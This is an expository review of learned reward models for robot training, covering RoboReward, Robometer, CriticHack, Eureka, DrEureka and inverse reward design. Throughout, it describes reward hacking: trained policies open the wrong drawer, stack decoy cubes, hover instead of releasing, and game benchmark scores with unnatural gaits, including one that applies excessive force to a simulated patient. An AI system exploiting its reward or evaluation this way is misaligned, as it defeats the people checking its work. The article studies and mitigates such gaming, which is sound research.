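A vision-language model is a neural network trained on huge collections of images and text to answer questions about pictures or videos. As a reward model for a robot, it takes camera frames and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", and returns a score for the robot's progress or the likelihood that the task is done. A new task needs only a new instruction, so robots could practise many tasks without a person to design a reward or judge the attempts for each one. But the score is a learned estimate, and a robot that trains on it will find and exploit some of its errors.

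### From matching pictures with words to grading videos

Early versions of the idea compared a picture with a sentence. A model called CLIP turns each of them into a list of numbers, and the two lists point in similar directions when the sentence describes the picture. If o is the list for the current camera image and l the list for the instruction, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

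r = (o · l) / (|o| |l|)

Designers often multiply this score by a small weight and add it to a reward of 1 for finishing the task. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined such rewards on simulated manipulation tasks. CLIP's embeddings grouped the images by camera angle more than by task. When an arm pressed a button perfectly, the score fluctuated and sometimes fell as the arm got closer. Irrelevant movements also earned small positive scores, which can add up. If an idle robot scores 0.2 per step and the weight is 0.05, it earns 5 points over 500 steps, five times the reward for finishing. *MARVL* therefore estimates a threshold from the scores in the first 10,000 steps and shrinks anything below it towards zero.

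Newer reward models learn from videos of robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models that grade a whole episode from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose grades after finding in simulation that robots learned nearly as well from a learned progress score as from the true reward, but much worse from a learned success-or-failure label.

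Public robot datasets contain mostly successes, so Lee and colleagues made failures out of them by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short, before the task was finished. Together with real attempts graded by people, these gave 45,072 training examples. Training the smaller of their two models without the manufactured failures raised its average error on test videos from 0.85 grades to 1.45.

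In a comparison of 22 models on 2,831 test videos with human-checked grades, the larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error, 0.67 grades. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically to reason about robots, came eleventh with 0.91.

### What wrong grades do to a robot

Lee and colleagues then used the grades to train a physical arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling a drawer open. The arm started with a diffusion policy, which generates a movement by refining random numbers in steps. The table gives the success rates over 20 trials.

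| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, a 5-point difference is a single trial, so Gemini's reward had no clear effect on the monkey task. Lee and colleagues looked at individual grades to find out why. In one video, the gripper missed the handle and ended up beside it with the drawer still closed, and the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the arm opened the drawer, and the model gave the attempt 2. In a third, the arm was still holding the monkey above the towel when the video ended, and the model gave the attempt 5.

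An arm that earns full reward for holding the toy in the air gains nothing by letting go. In OpenAI's earlier experiment, a hovering hand also earned reward for appearing to have finished its task, but there the camera angle had misled people, whereas here a person could easily see the mistake.

Lee and colleagues also asked the model to describe the videos. It identified the objects correctly, even the label on a can in the background. But its description of the failed drawer attempt included fingers closing around the handle and dragging the box, and its description of the successful attempt ended before the grasp. The researchers suggest that the model filled in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. The examples come from a 2025 model and show what kinds of errors occur, but not how often.

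In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used RoboReward to train a physical arm and found that it often gave the maximum grade when the arm picked up the wrong object. The program then counted the attempt as a success, ended it, and reinforced the mistake.

The Robometer model learns from more than a million recordings of 21 types of robot, including many failures. In a successful recording of T frames, frame t gets the progress label t/T, so the middle frame counts as half done. Failed attempts have no such obvious scale, so Robometer also learns to predict which of two videos better fulfils the instruction. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task, some contain two different tasks, and some contain a success and a copy of it that runs backwards partway through. For a single video, the trained model returns a progress score and a success probability for every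 frame.

In the same kind of training on a physical arm, Robometer raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the arm reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Both comparisons rest on 20 trials per policy.

### The wrong drawer

These results suggest that a designer can decide whether to trust a reward model by checking that it scores successes above failures, and then that the robot succeeds more often after training. *CriticHack*, from October 2026, describes a reward model that passed both checks even though the robot also learned to do the wrong thing.

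In the main task, a simulated arm faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open, and the instruction is to open the middle drawer. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. They counted a failed attempt as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. Both measurements came from the simulator, while the reward model received only pictures.

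The arm's diffusion policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in another 14.1%. The researchers then trained its whole movement-generating network, about 252 million parameters, by reinforcement learning. Each run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts. At the end of each attempt, Robometer received eight frames, and its success probability for the last frame was the entire reward.

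Five runs used this reward. Another five, otherwise identical, used a ground-truth reward, which was the fraction of the required 54 mm that the middle drawer had opened. The researchers tested every final policy on the same 512 attempts, generated from a fixed set of random seeds. They repeated the training with RoboReward and with Robometer's published recipe for reinforcement learning. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

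| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Under Robometer, the success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer and not the right one also rose, from 14% to 25%. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the second increase.

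The difference between the Robometer and ground-truth runs is unlikely to be due to chance. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every Robometer run and by at most 4.1 in every ground-truth run. Only 2 of the 252 ways to divide the ten runs into two groups of five give a gap this large (the actual division and the same one with the groups swapped), so the probability of such a result by chance is about 0.008. Three more runs of each kind gave the same separation.

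Robometer's published recipe has a further weakness on this task. The reward at each step is the predicted progress (at most 1) minus 1, and the attempt ends when the predicted success probability passes 0.6, so the robot loses points at nearly every step until then. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, but only 73% of successes did. The wrong-object failures also passed it earlier, on average at step 236 of 300, compared with step 295 for successes, so a robot that pulled the wrong drawer stopped losing points sooner.

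The researchers also ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the ground truth. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the ground truth. The 95% interval for the gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so training on Robometer clearly led to more of these failures, but how many more is uncertain.

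### Why the usual checks passed

The AUROC, a common measure of how well a score separates successes from failures, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall, but it was 0.539, barely above chance, when the only failures counted were wrong-object failures.

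The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, most of which made little progress. Robometer separated successes from the other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

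The researchers found the cause by rescoring stored frames under different instructions. Changing the instruction to "pick up the cup" lowered the scores almost to zero, so the scores did depend on the instruction. But with the instruction "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than those that opened the top one (0.60). Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

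The success rate rose because training turned attempts that achieved nothing into attempts that opened a drawer, and the reward hardly distinguished between the drawers. In a second set of runs, which began from another policy, the researchers compared each test attempt before and after training. Across five runs, 302 of the attempts that had achieved nothing became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

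### How optimisation changes the mix of outcomes

A short derivation shows which outcomes become more common. Suppose the starting policy produces outcome i with share pᵢ, and the reward model gives that outcome the score rᵢ. Training changes the shares to qᵢ. Many training methods discourage large departures from the starting policy, so assume that the new shares maximise

Σ qᵢrᵢ − β Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

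The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed and grows as the shares move away from where they began. The number β sets the price of moving, so a small β means strong optimisation. The solution follows in three steps:

1. At the maximum, moving a tiny share from one outcome to another cannot increase the total. The marginal value of each outcome, rᵢ − β ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) − β, must therefore be the same for all of them.
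2. It follows that ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) equals rᵢ/β minus a constant.
3. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the shares add up to 1, gives qᵢ = pᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Σ pⱼ exp(rⱼ/β).

Optimisation multiplies each outcome's share by exp(score/β), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If attempts with the same outcome have different scores, the multiplier is the average of exp(score/β) over them. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average over all attempts, so it can become more common without scoring higher than success.

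This example uses the real starting shares from the drawer task, 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-object failures and 68.7% other failures, with invented scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.20. At β = 1 the multipliers are 2.23, 2.18 and 1.22. Multiplying each share by its multiplier gives 0.383, 0.308 and 0.839, which add up to 1.530, so the new shares are about 25%, 20% and 55%. Successes and wrong-object failures both rise because both score well above the overall average of 0.385.

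Stronger optimisation eventually makes even a tiny difference between the two scores matter. The table continues the example and also swaps the two scores.

| β | Success, wrong object (scores 0.80, 0.78) | Success, wrong object (scores 0.78, 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17%, 14% | 17%, 14% |
| 1 | 25%, 20% | 25%, 21% |
| 0.1 | 59%, 40% | 50%, 50% |
| 0.01 | 90%, 10% | 14%, 86% |

At β = 1 the columns are almost identical, so a designer could not tell from the success rate which one applied. With the swapped scores, success rises at first and then collapses below its starting level. *CriticHack* contains real examples of this collapse. In a simpler version of the experiment, the researchers froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose which of 24 fixed patterns of random numbers to feed it. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes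 fell from 12 to 4.

The rule approximates full training. To test it, the researchers reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until their average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, and the eight Robometer runs produced increases of 10.0 and 10.2. For a reward that combined Robometer with a success classifier, the rule predicted a 27.7-point increase in success, but training produced 15.5. Reweighting can only make existing behaviour more or less common, while training a whole network can also produce new movements.

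### A prediction made before training

An explanation is more convincing if it predicts results than if it only fits them afterwards, so the researchers turned to a stacking task. An arm must place a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube, the decoy, lies nearby. The starting policy tended to pick a cube by its position, whatever its colour. Because it stacked the decoy in place of the target, the decoy's score should be compared with the target's score, not with the average over all attempts.

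Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, stacking the decoy from the higher-scoring position scored 0.67 on average, against 0.55 for stacking the target from the other. The rule therefore predicted that the arm would learn to stack the decoy in this arrangement and would stop doing so if the cubes swapped places. A third arrangement mixed the red decoy with a blue one, which Robometer distinguished from the target more easily. The rule predicted no increase in decoy stacking there either.

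| Arrangement | Prediction | Decoy stacked, before and after training on Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the favoured position | More decoy stacks | 20% → 69% |
| Target in the favoured position | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Near-red or blue decoy in the favoured position | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. In the two safe arrangements, the same reward model raised task success to 88% and 84%, so how well Robometer worked depended on where the cubes lay. With the ground-truth reward, decoy stacks disappeared in every arrangement.

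The same reasoning gives designers a test they can run before training. They run the starting policy once, label each outcome, score every attempt with the reward model, and check whether the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and without a simulator a person can label the videos by hand. The test was right for all nine combinations of task, reward and starting policy that the researchers tried, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training.

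The test only works for failures that someone has thought of. Wrong-object failures have an obvious definition, but a designer who never imagined that the arm might scratch the cabinet would not have a category for scoring it. The test also requires the starting policy to produce the failure at least occasionally.

### Putting the other objects back

The researchers considered two simple fixes, but neither worked. Optimising more gently only delays the problem, because wrong-object failures grew at every stage of training. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the ranking worse, because naming the top drawer raised the scores of attempts that had opened the middle drawer.

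The repair that worked removes the evidence that misleads the model. After an attempt in simulation, the program reloads the stored state for each of the eight frames, returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, and redraws the frames for Robometer to score. If the arm was told to open the middle drawer but opened only the upper one, the new frames show the arm beside two closed drawers. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, while the scores of successes fell only slightly.

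Training on these scores increased success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the ground truth. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, wrong-object failures were 10.8%, less than half the rate after training on the original scores. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help, which confirms that the improvement came from the reset.

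A blunter rule gives no reward whenever an unnamed object moves. This failed on the drawer task because the starting policy had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore its state, so a robot learning in a real kitchen cannot use it. It also erases whatever the arm did to other objects, so the reward does not discourage the robot from disturbing them. An arm that opened both drawers would score as well as one that opened only the middle drawer, though the ground-truth reward has the same gap. The repair would not help with the toy monkey above the towel either, because there the model misjudged the object named in the instruction. The tests covered only two simulated tasks and one physical task, and the drawer policies trained on the repaired scores still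 succeeded in less than a third of attempts.

### Failures that look like progress

Wrong-object failures are one kind of failed attempt that looks like progress. The usual test of progress scores is poor at finding such attempts because it measures how closely the scores follow the order of the frames in a successful video. A score that simply rose steadily with time would get a perfect correlation of 1. On scenes that Robometer had not trained on, Liang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 for a version that learned only progress labels and 0.94 for the full version. The gap was much larger when they tested whether each version ranked failed, partial and successful attempts in the right order. On a scale from −1 to 1, the results were 0.31 and 0.64.

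A survey from November 2026 tested for this directly. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Guoqiang Liang, not the Anthony Liang of Robometer), reviewed 114 methods and built a benchmark called RRM-Bench-1K. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots, with labels for which parts of the task are fulfilled at each moment and whether each camera view shows enough to judge. The videos contrast cases that usual test sets rarely separate:

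- the robot moves, but the movement has no effect;
- the robot completes an action but breaks a condition, for example by using the wrong destination;
- the robot achieves something and then undoes it;
- the camera does not show the decisive part of the scene.

The survey team ran 27 evaluators on videos of robot attempts. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between videos. Scores for individual frames tracked elapsed time more closely than task completion, so a robot rewarded frame by frame could earn credit for carrying on after a mistake. RoboReward filtered finished attempts well but was the worst at detecting lost progress, as might be expected of a model trained to grade the end of an episode. No evaluator signalled when the decisive view was missing. A robot whose arm blocked the camera would therefore still get a score, and if that score was high, training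 could make the robot block the camera more often.

Some of the failures these models miss are unsafe. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with people's judgements of real robot attempts: one trained on altered recordings of successes, GPT-5 with a prompt, and a vision-language model trained to predict progress. For picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better in 72% to 77% of pairs. For using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, they agreed in 52% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

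In one video, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high rewards. Training on these scores would not teach a robot to avoid the bowl. In another video, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some beside it, and two of the models raised their scores frame by frame during the spill. The measured disagreement may partly reflect the method, because Tian and colleagues added up each model's scores over all frames. A long, clumsy attempt can then outscore a short, good one even if every frame is scored fairly.

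One paper argues that reward models see too few real failures. In its tests, adding written descriptions of failed attempts to GPT-5's prompt made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding frame-by-frame scores for a failed attempt improved it by about 10% on the hardest ones.

One objection is that the models lack information, such as grip force, rather than examples of failure. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the same attempts correctly without feeling the forces. That answers the objection for the failures in their videos, but not for damage that nobody can see. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer cannot recognise a failure caused by contact forces until it becomes visible. Another objection is that a model could report when it is unsure. Tian and colleagues respond that it is very hard to calibrate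 a model's false reports of success without examples of failure.

Collecting failures on a real robot takes robot time and can break things. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, simulated them instead by making an arm collide, miss its grasp or drop the object, and lowered the progress labels after each accident. On a scale from 0 to 1, their model's average error was 0.08, against 0.23 for RoboReward 8B and 0.37 for Robometer. The test labels followed the same scheme as their training labels, which favours their model. On recordings from a physical robot, its error was 0.26, against 0.48 and 0.52 for the other two.

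### The case for using these models

The robots in these studies did get better at their tasks. RoboReward raised a drawer-opening arm's success rate from 10% to 80%, and training on Robometer raised success by 10 points even in the drawer experiment that went wrong. A person's judgement gave better results than RoboReward on the physical arm, but the person had to grade every attempt. These models are harder to justify where a simulator or a person can supply the true reward, and their main use is for the many physical tasks that have no such measurement.

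A designer can also combine a reward model with another source of reward. Fang and colleagues kept the simulator's true reward of 1 for success and added their model's progress score after every five steps. They multiplied each score by 5 divided by the maximum number of steps, so the added scores could total at most 1 over an episode. This worked as well as or better than the true reward alone.

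Another option in the survey is to use the progress score as the potential in potential-based shaping. The model's errors could then slow learning, but they would not change which policy is best under the ordinary reward.

A model's scoring errors do less harm when its scores are not used as a reward. A program that chooses between a few recorded attempts needs only their order to be right, and the recordings cannot change in response to the scores, whereas a robot in training produces new attempts and the reward steers it towards whatever the model overrates. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to pick out useful segments from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot. Policies trained on those segments succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as policies trained on the best alternative selection. They also used Robometer to detect failures in 100 attempts by an arm in unfamiliar scenes.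 Its F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward.

Filtering does not remove the errors, however. *CriticHack* collected nearly 21,000 drawer attempts from one starting policy and the policies trained from it. Of the 256 attempts that Robometer scored highest, 156 had opened the wrong drawer. A robot trained to copy those 256 would mostly learn to open the wrong drawer, but a person can check 256 videos in an afternoon before training begins.

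## Who writes the reward

Designers usually write a first version of a reward function, train a policy, watch the robot, change a term or a weight, and train again. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their published rewards for self-driving cars. They received replies about eight publications, all of which had used some form of trial and error. Since 2023, language models have taken over part of this work, but people still have to decide what counts as success.

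### Fitting a reward by trial and error

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. It studies the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The task is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. A reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

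Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, using the same algorithm with different settings. The rewards' rankings at discount rates of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it spent about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps without hunger at γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit when it suits one learning setup at the expense of others. Such a reward can make a comparison between two algorithms unfair, because the designer may have tuned it for one of them.

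They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit, meaning they had tried another reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. This choice was not necessarily a mistake, since the researchers had asked only for the best agent and paid a bonus for it.

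More seriously, 53% of the participants submitted a reward that did not express the task in every layout. Most of them had ranked the four situations by how good each one seemed, without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. With this reward, an agent can stay at the water and drink forever, earning about 0.3 a step without eating.

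Suppose the food is nine steps away. Even if the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, it earns 2.7 points on the way and about 10 while it eats (thirst returns after ten steps on average), then loses 9 on the walk back. That makes about 3.7 points in 28 steps, compared with 8.4 for staying at the water.

Nearly all participants (97%) added rewards for subgoals, although every available algorithm could learn the task without them. The study covers only one tiny world, but a reward for a real robot has many more terms, which create more chances for both kinds of mistake.

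### A language model that revises its own rewards

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the cycle in simulation. Unlike a vision-language model that scores video, the language model in Eureka writes the program that computes the reward. The search works like this:

1. A script extracts the parts of the simulator's code that define the robot's state and actions, such as joint angles, fingertip positions and the object's position and orientation. It leaves out any existing reward.
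2. The language model, GPT-4, receives this code, a short description of the task and general advice on writing rewards. It writes 16 reward functions.
3. A standard learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each reward function that runs.
4. The program scores each policy with a fitness function, a measure of success that comes with the task, and keeps the best reward.
5. The language model receives that reward along with the fitness score and the value of every reward term at intervals during training. The instructions suggest, for example, rescaling, rewriting or dropping a term that hardly changes.
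6. The language model writes 16 new versions, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times per task, which makes 400 candidate rewards. The statistics in step 5 matter because a fitness score can show that a policy failed but not which reward term caused the failure. Without them, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka was tested on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot, and its rewards were compared with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. It matched or beat the researchers' rewards on all nine tasks in one group and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in the other. Those 24 tasks make up the 83% on which the paper reports that Eureka beat human experts, so that figure seems to include ties. The average improvement was 52%. With a staged training plan, Eureka also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen.

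The search selects rewards by their results, so a term may not do what its name suggests. One reward in the paper, for a hand that turns an object to a target orientation, includes an "angular velocity penalty". If the object spins at a speed s above 0.5, the penalty is

0.2 × exp(−5 × (s − 0.5))

and below 0.5 it is zero. A spin just over the threshold costs nearly 0.2, but a spin at 1.5 costs only about 0.001. The term therefore penalises moderate spinning and hardly affects fast spinning.

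### The measure that guides the search

In symbols, Eureka looks for the reward R that maximises

F(A(R))

where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces when it trains on R, and F is the fitness function. Someone still has to write F. This is easier than writing a reward for training, because F only has to score finished policies and can be all-or-nothing. For one of the tasks, F checks whether a cabinet is open by more than a set amount.

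But F can also be a poor proxy for the task. One of the two-handed tasks is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. F gives full marks when the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, whether or not any water leaves the kettle. A policy that held a full kettle beside the bucket would pass, so the search would not favor a reward that taught the hands to pour.

People can also take the place of F, as when Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe in words what to change. The language model then revised the reward. When 20 other people compared videos, most preferred this humanoid, which ran more slowly but with a steadier and safer gait, to the one from the automatic search, which had optimised only for speed.

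### From simulation to a real quadruped

A fitness function that measures only simulated performance can favour policies that strain the motors. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *DrEureka* by adding safety instructions to the task description. Their four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, had to run at 2 metres per second. The added instructions were to move smoothly and steadily, keep the torso upright and about 0.34 metres above the ground, and keep the joints within their limits.

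The resulting reward multiplied five terms:

exp(−|speed − 2|) × exp(−5 × height error) × exp(−5 × tilt error) × (1 if all joints are within their limits, otherwise 0) × exp(−0.1 × change in command)

A perfect run earns 1 per step and standing still in a perfect posture earns 0.14. Speed cannot make up for a bad posture, as with the product used for the wheeled Jetbot, and exceeding a joint limit earns nothing. Because the reward is never negative, the robot gains nothing by falling early.

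DrEureka also used domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. The language model chose 16 sets of ranges for these properties. The table gives the results on a 5-metre track in the laboratory.

| Training | Speed (metres per second) | Distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
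| Reward and randomisation designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka reward without safety instructions, no randomisation | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka reward with safety instructions, no randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka reward and randomisation, average of 16 policies | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka reward and randomisation, best of 16 policies | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The second and third rows differ only in the reward, so the safety instructions probably made the difference between a robot that could not walk and one that nearly matched the human design. The reward written without them penalised jerky commands and body rotation, but it had no terms for height, posture or joint limits. The average of the 16 policies is a fairer comparison with the human design than the best policy, because the researchers had to test all 16 on the robot to find the best.

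For the safety requirements, a person chose the torso height and listed the qualities of a good gait, much as a designer would when choosing the terms of a locomotion reward. The language model turned these requirements into code and balanced them against speed.

The team also used DrEureka to train the robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward. The robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, where a tether limited its movement, and for over four minutes in outdoor tests.

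### Newer searches and the policies that fooled them

Researchers have since proposed many variations on Eureka. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. REvolve, which keeps several groups of promising rewards instead of only the best one, performed best. RDA had a vision-language model rate images of the trained robot, while the other five used the benchmark's measure of success.

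The researchers then tested 30 design choices, such as showing the language model a longer history, and found that only four clearly helped. They added a few simple choices to RDA to build two methods that beat all six. ERA-S, which ranks rewards with the benchmark's own reward, came first, and ERA-U, which uses a vision-language judge, came second.

High scores did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its movement looked. Nine of the 67 clips from tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the benchmark's target, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the benchmark was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand. One hopped while facing backwards, the other rocked in place, and both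 earned comparable scores.

In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Searches that ranked rewards by benchmark score could not be relied on to catch such cases, because they would rank a policy that exploits the benchmark highly. Searches that used a vision-language judge could not be relied on either. The judge was least accurate on the best policies, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people's ratings differed by about 0.23. Some of the videos it rated did not show the relevant part of the scene, which the researchers discovered only by watching them.

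Human ratings of task completion also have limits. They agreed closely with the benchmark on simple arm tasks (correlation 0.78) but weakly on the patient-care tasks (0.36), where success depends on forces that a video does not show. Both raters also co-wrote the study. The finding of excessive force is more certain because the simulator measured the force.

Some methods test a reward before training on it. CARD checks whether a new reward scores stored successes above stored failures. This can catch a badly written reward, but only if someone has identified the successes correctly. During the development of ERA-U, a similar check tested whether each reward scored an expert controller above random movement, and it rejected none of about 600 candidates. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) proposes using training diagnostics to flag common faults while a language model revises a reward. *Towards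 Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) instead measures whether a reward ranks behaviours in the same order as a person does. This measure can mislead the designer if the person's stated preferences differ from what they want.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Even a careful designer cannot test every situation. In the Hungry Thirsty study, 25 of the 30 participants wrote rewards that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 wrote rewards that also worked when the two were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, the method that kept a grid-world robot out of the lava by treating its written reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted.

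Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of squares of each terrain. Let w̃ be the weights of the proxy reward, w* those of the true reward, and M̃ the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of the routes that w̃ produces in M̃. The probability that the designer would write w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

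In words, a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour the designer likes in the training environment. The number β represents the designer's skill. At β = 0 every reward is equally likely, and at large β the designer almost always picks one of the best.

The robot knows w̃ and wants to estimate w*, so it reverses the formula with Bayes' rule:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w* · φ̃) / Z(w*)

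P(w*) is the probability of the weights before the robot received the written reward. Z(w*) is the sum of exp(β w* · φ) over every reward the designer could have written, where φ is the feature count that each one produces. Z(w*) keeps the robot from favouring weights that give every route a high reward.

In the lava example, the training map has only dirt, grass and a target. The lava count is zero for every possible reward, so the lava weight has no effect on the exponential or Z. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from a reward with a lava weight of 0, and every possible lava weight remains as likely as before. The robot does learn about grass, because different grass weights would have produced different routes.

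Suppose the robot then reaches a map with lava. The target is worth 20 points and each dirt square subtracts 1. One route crosses three dirt squares and two lava squares, and the other crosses nine dirt squares. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible lava weights.

| Lava weight | Route across the lava | Route around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −3 | 11 |
| 0 (as written) | 17 | 11 |
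| +10 | 37 | 11 |
| Average | 17 | 11 |
| Worst case | −3 | 11 |

A robot that follows the written reward crosses the lava. So does a robot that averages over the possible weights, because the average does not reflect how uncertain they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among the likely weights, which leads it around the lava. In their tests, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route.

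The worst case also depends on which reference point scores zero. Of those tested, the average feature counts from training worked best. This choice encourages the robot to behave in a new place much as it did in training.

In a harder version of the test, the robot had no lava detector. Each terrain produced a pattern of 50 sensor values, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The robot still avoided the lava when the reward was based directly on the sensor values. It did worse when the reward was based on a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target squares, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

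Most of the computation goes into Z. With four terrains and nine possible weights for each, the designer could have written 9⁴ = 6,561 rewards, and the robot must find the best route for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One adds up a random sample of possible rewards. The other treats the route produced by the written reward as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, then applies inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from behaviour. Both still require planning, which is manageable on a small grid, but for a walking robot each planning problem could be a full training run.

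The robot's caution would also have made it avoid the unfamiliar squares if they had been gold. The method needs a set of possible rewards that includes one close to the true reward, and the experiments used only weighted sums. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

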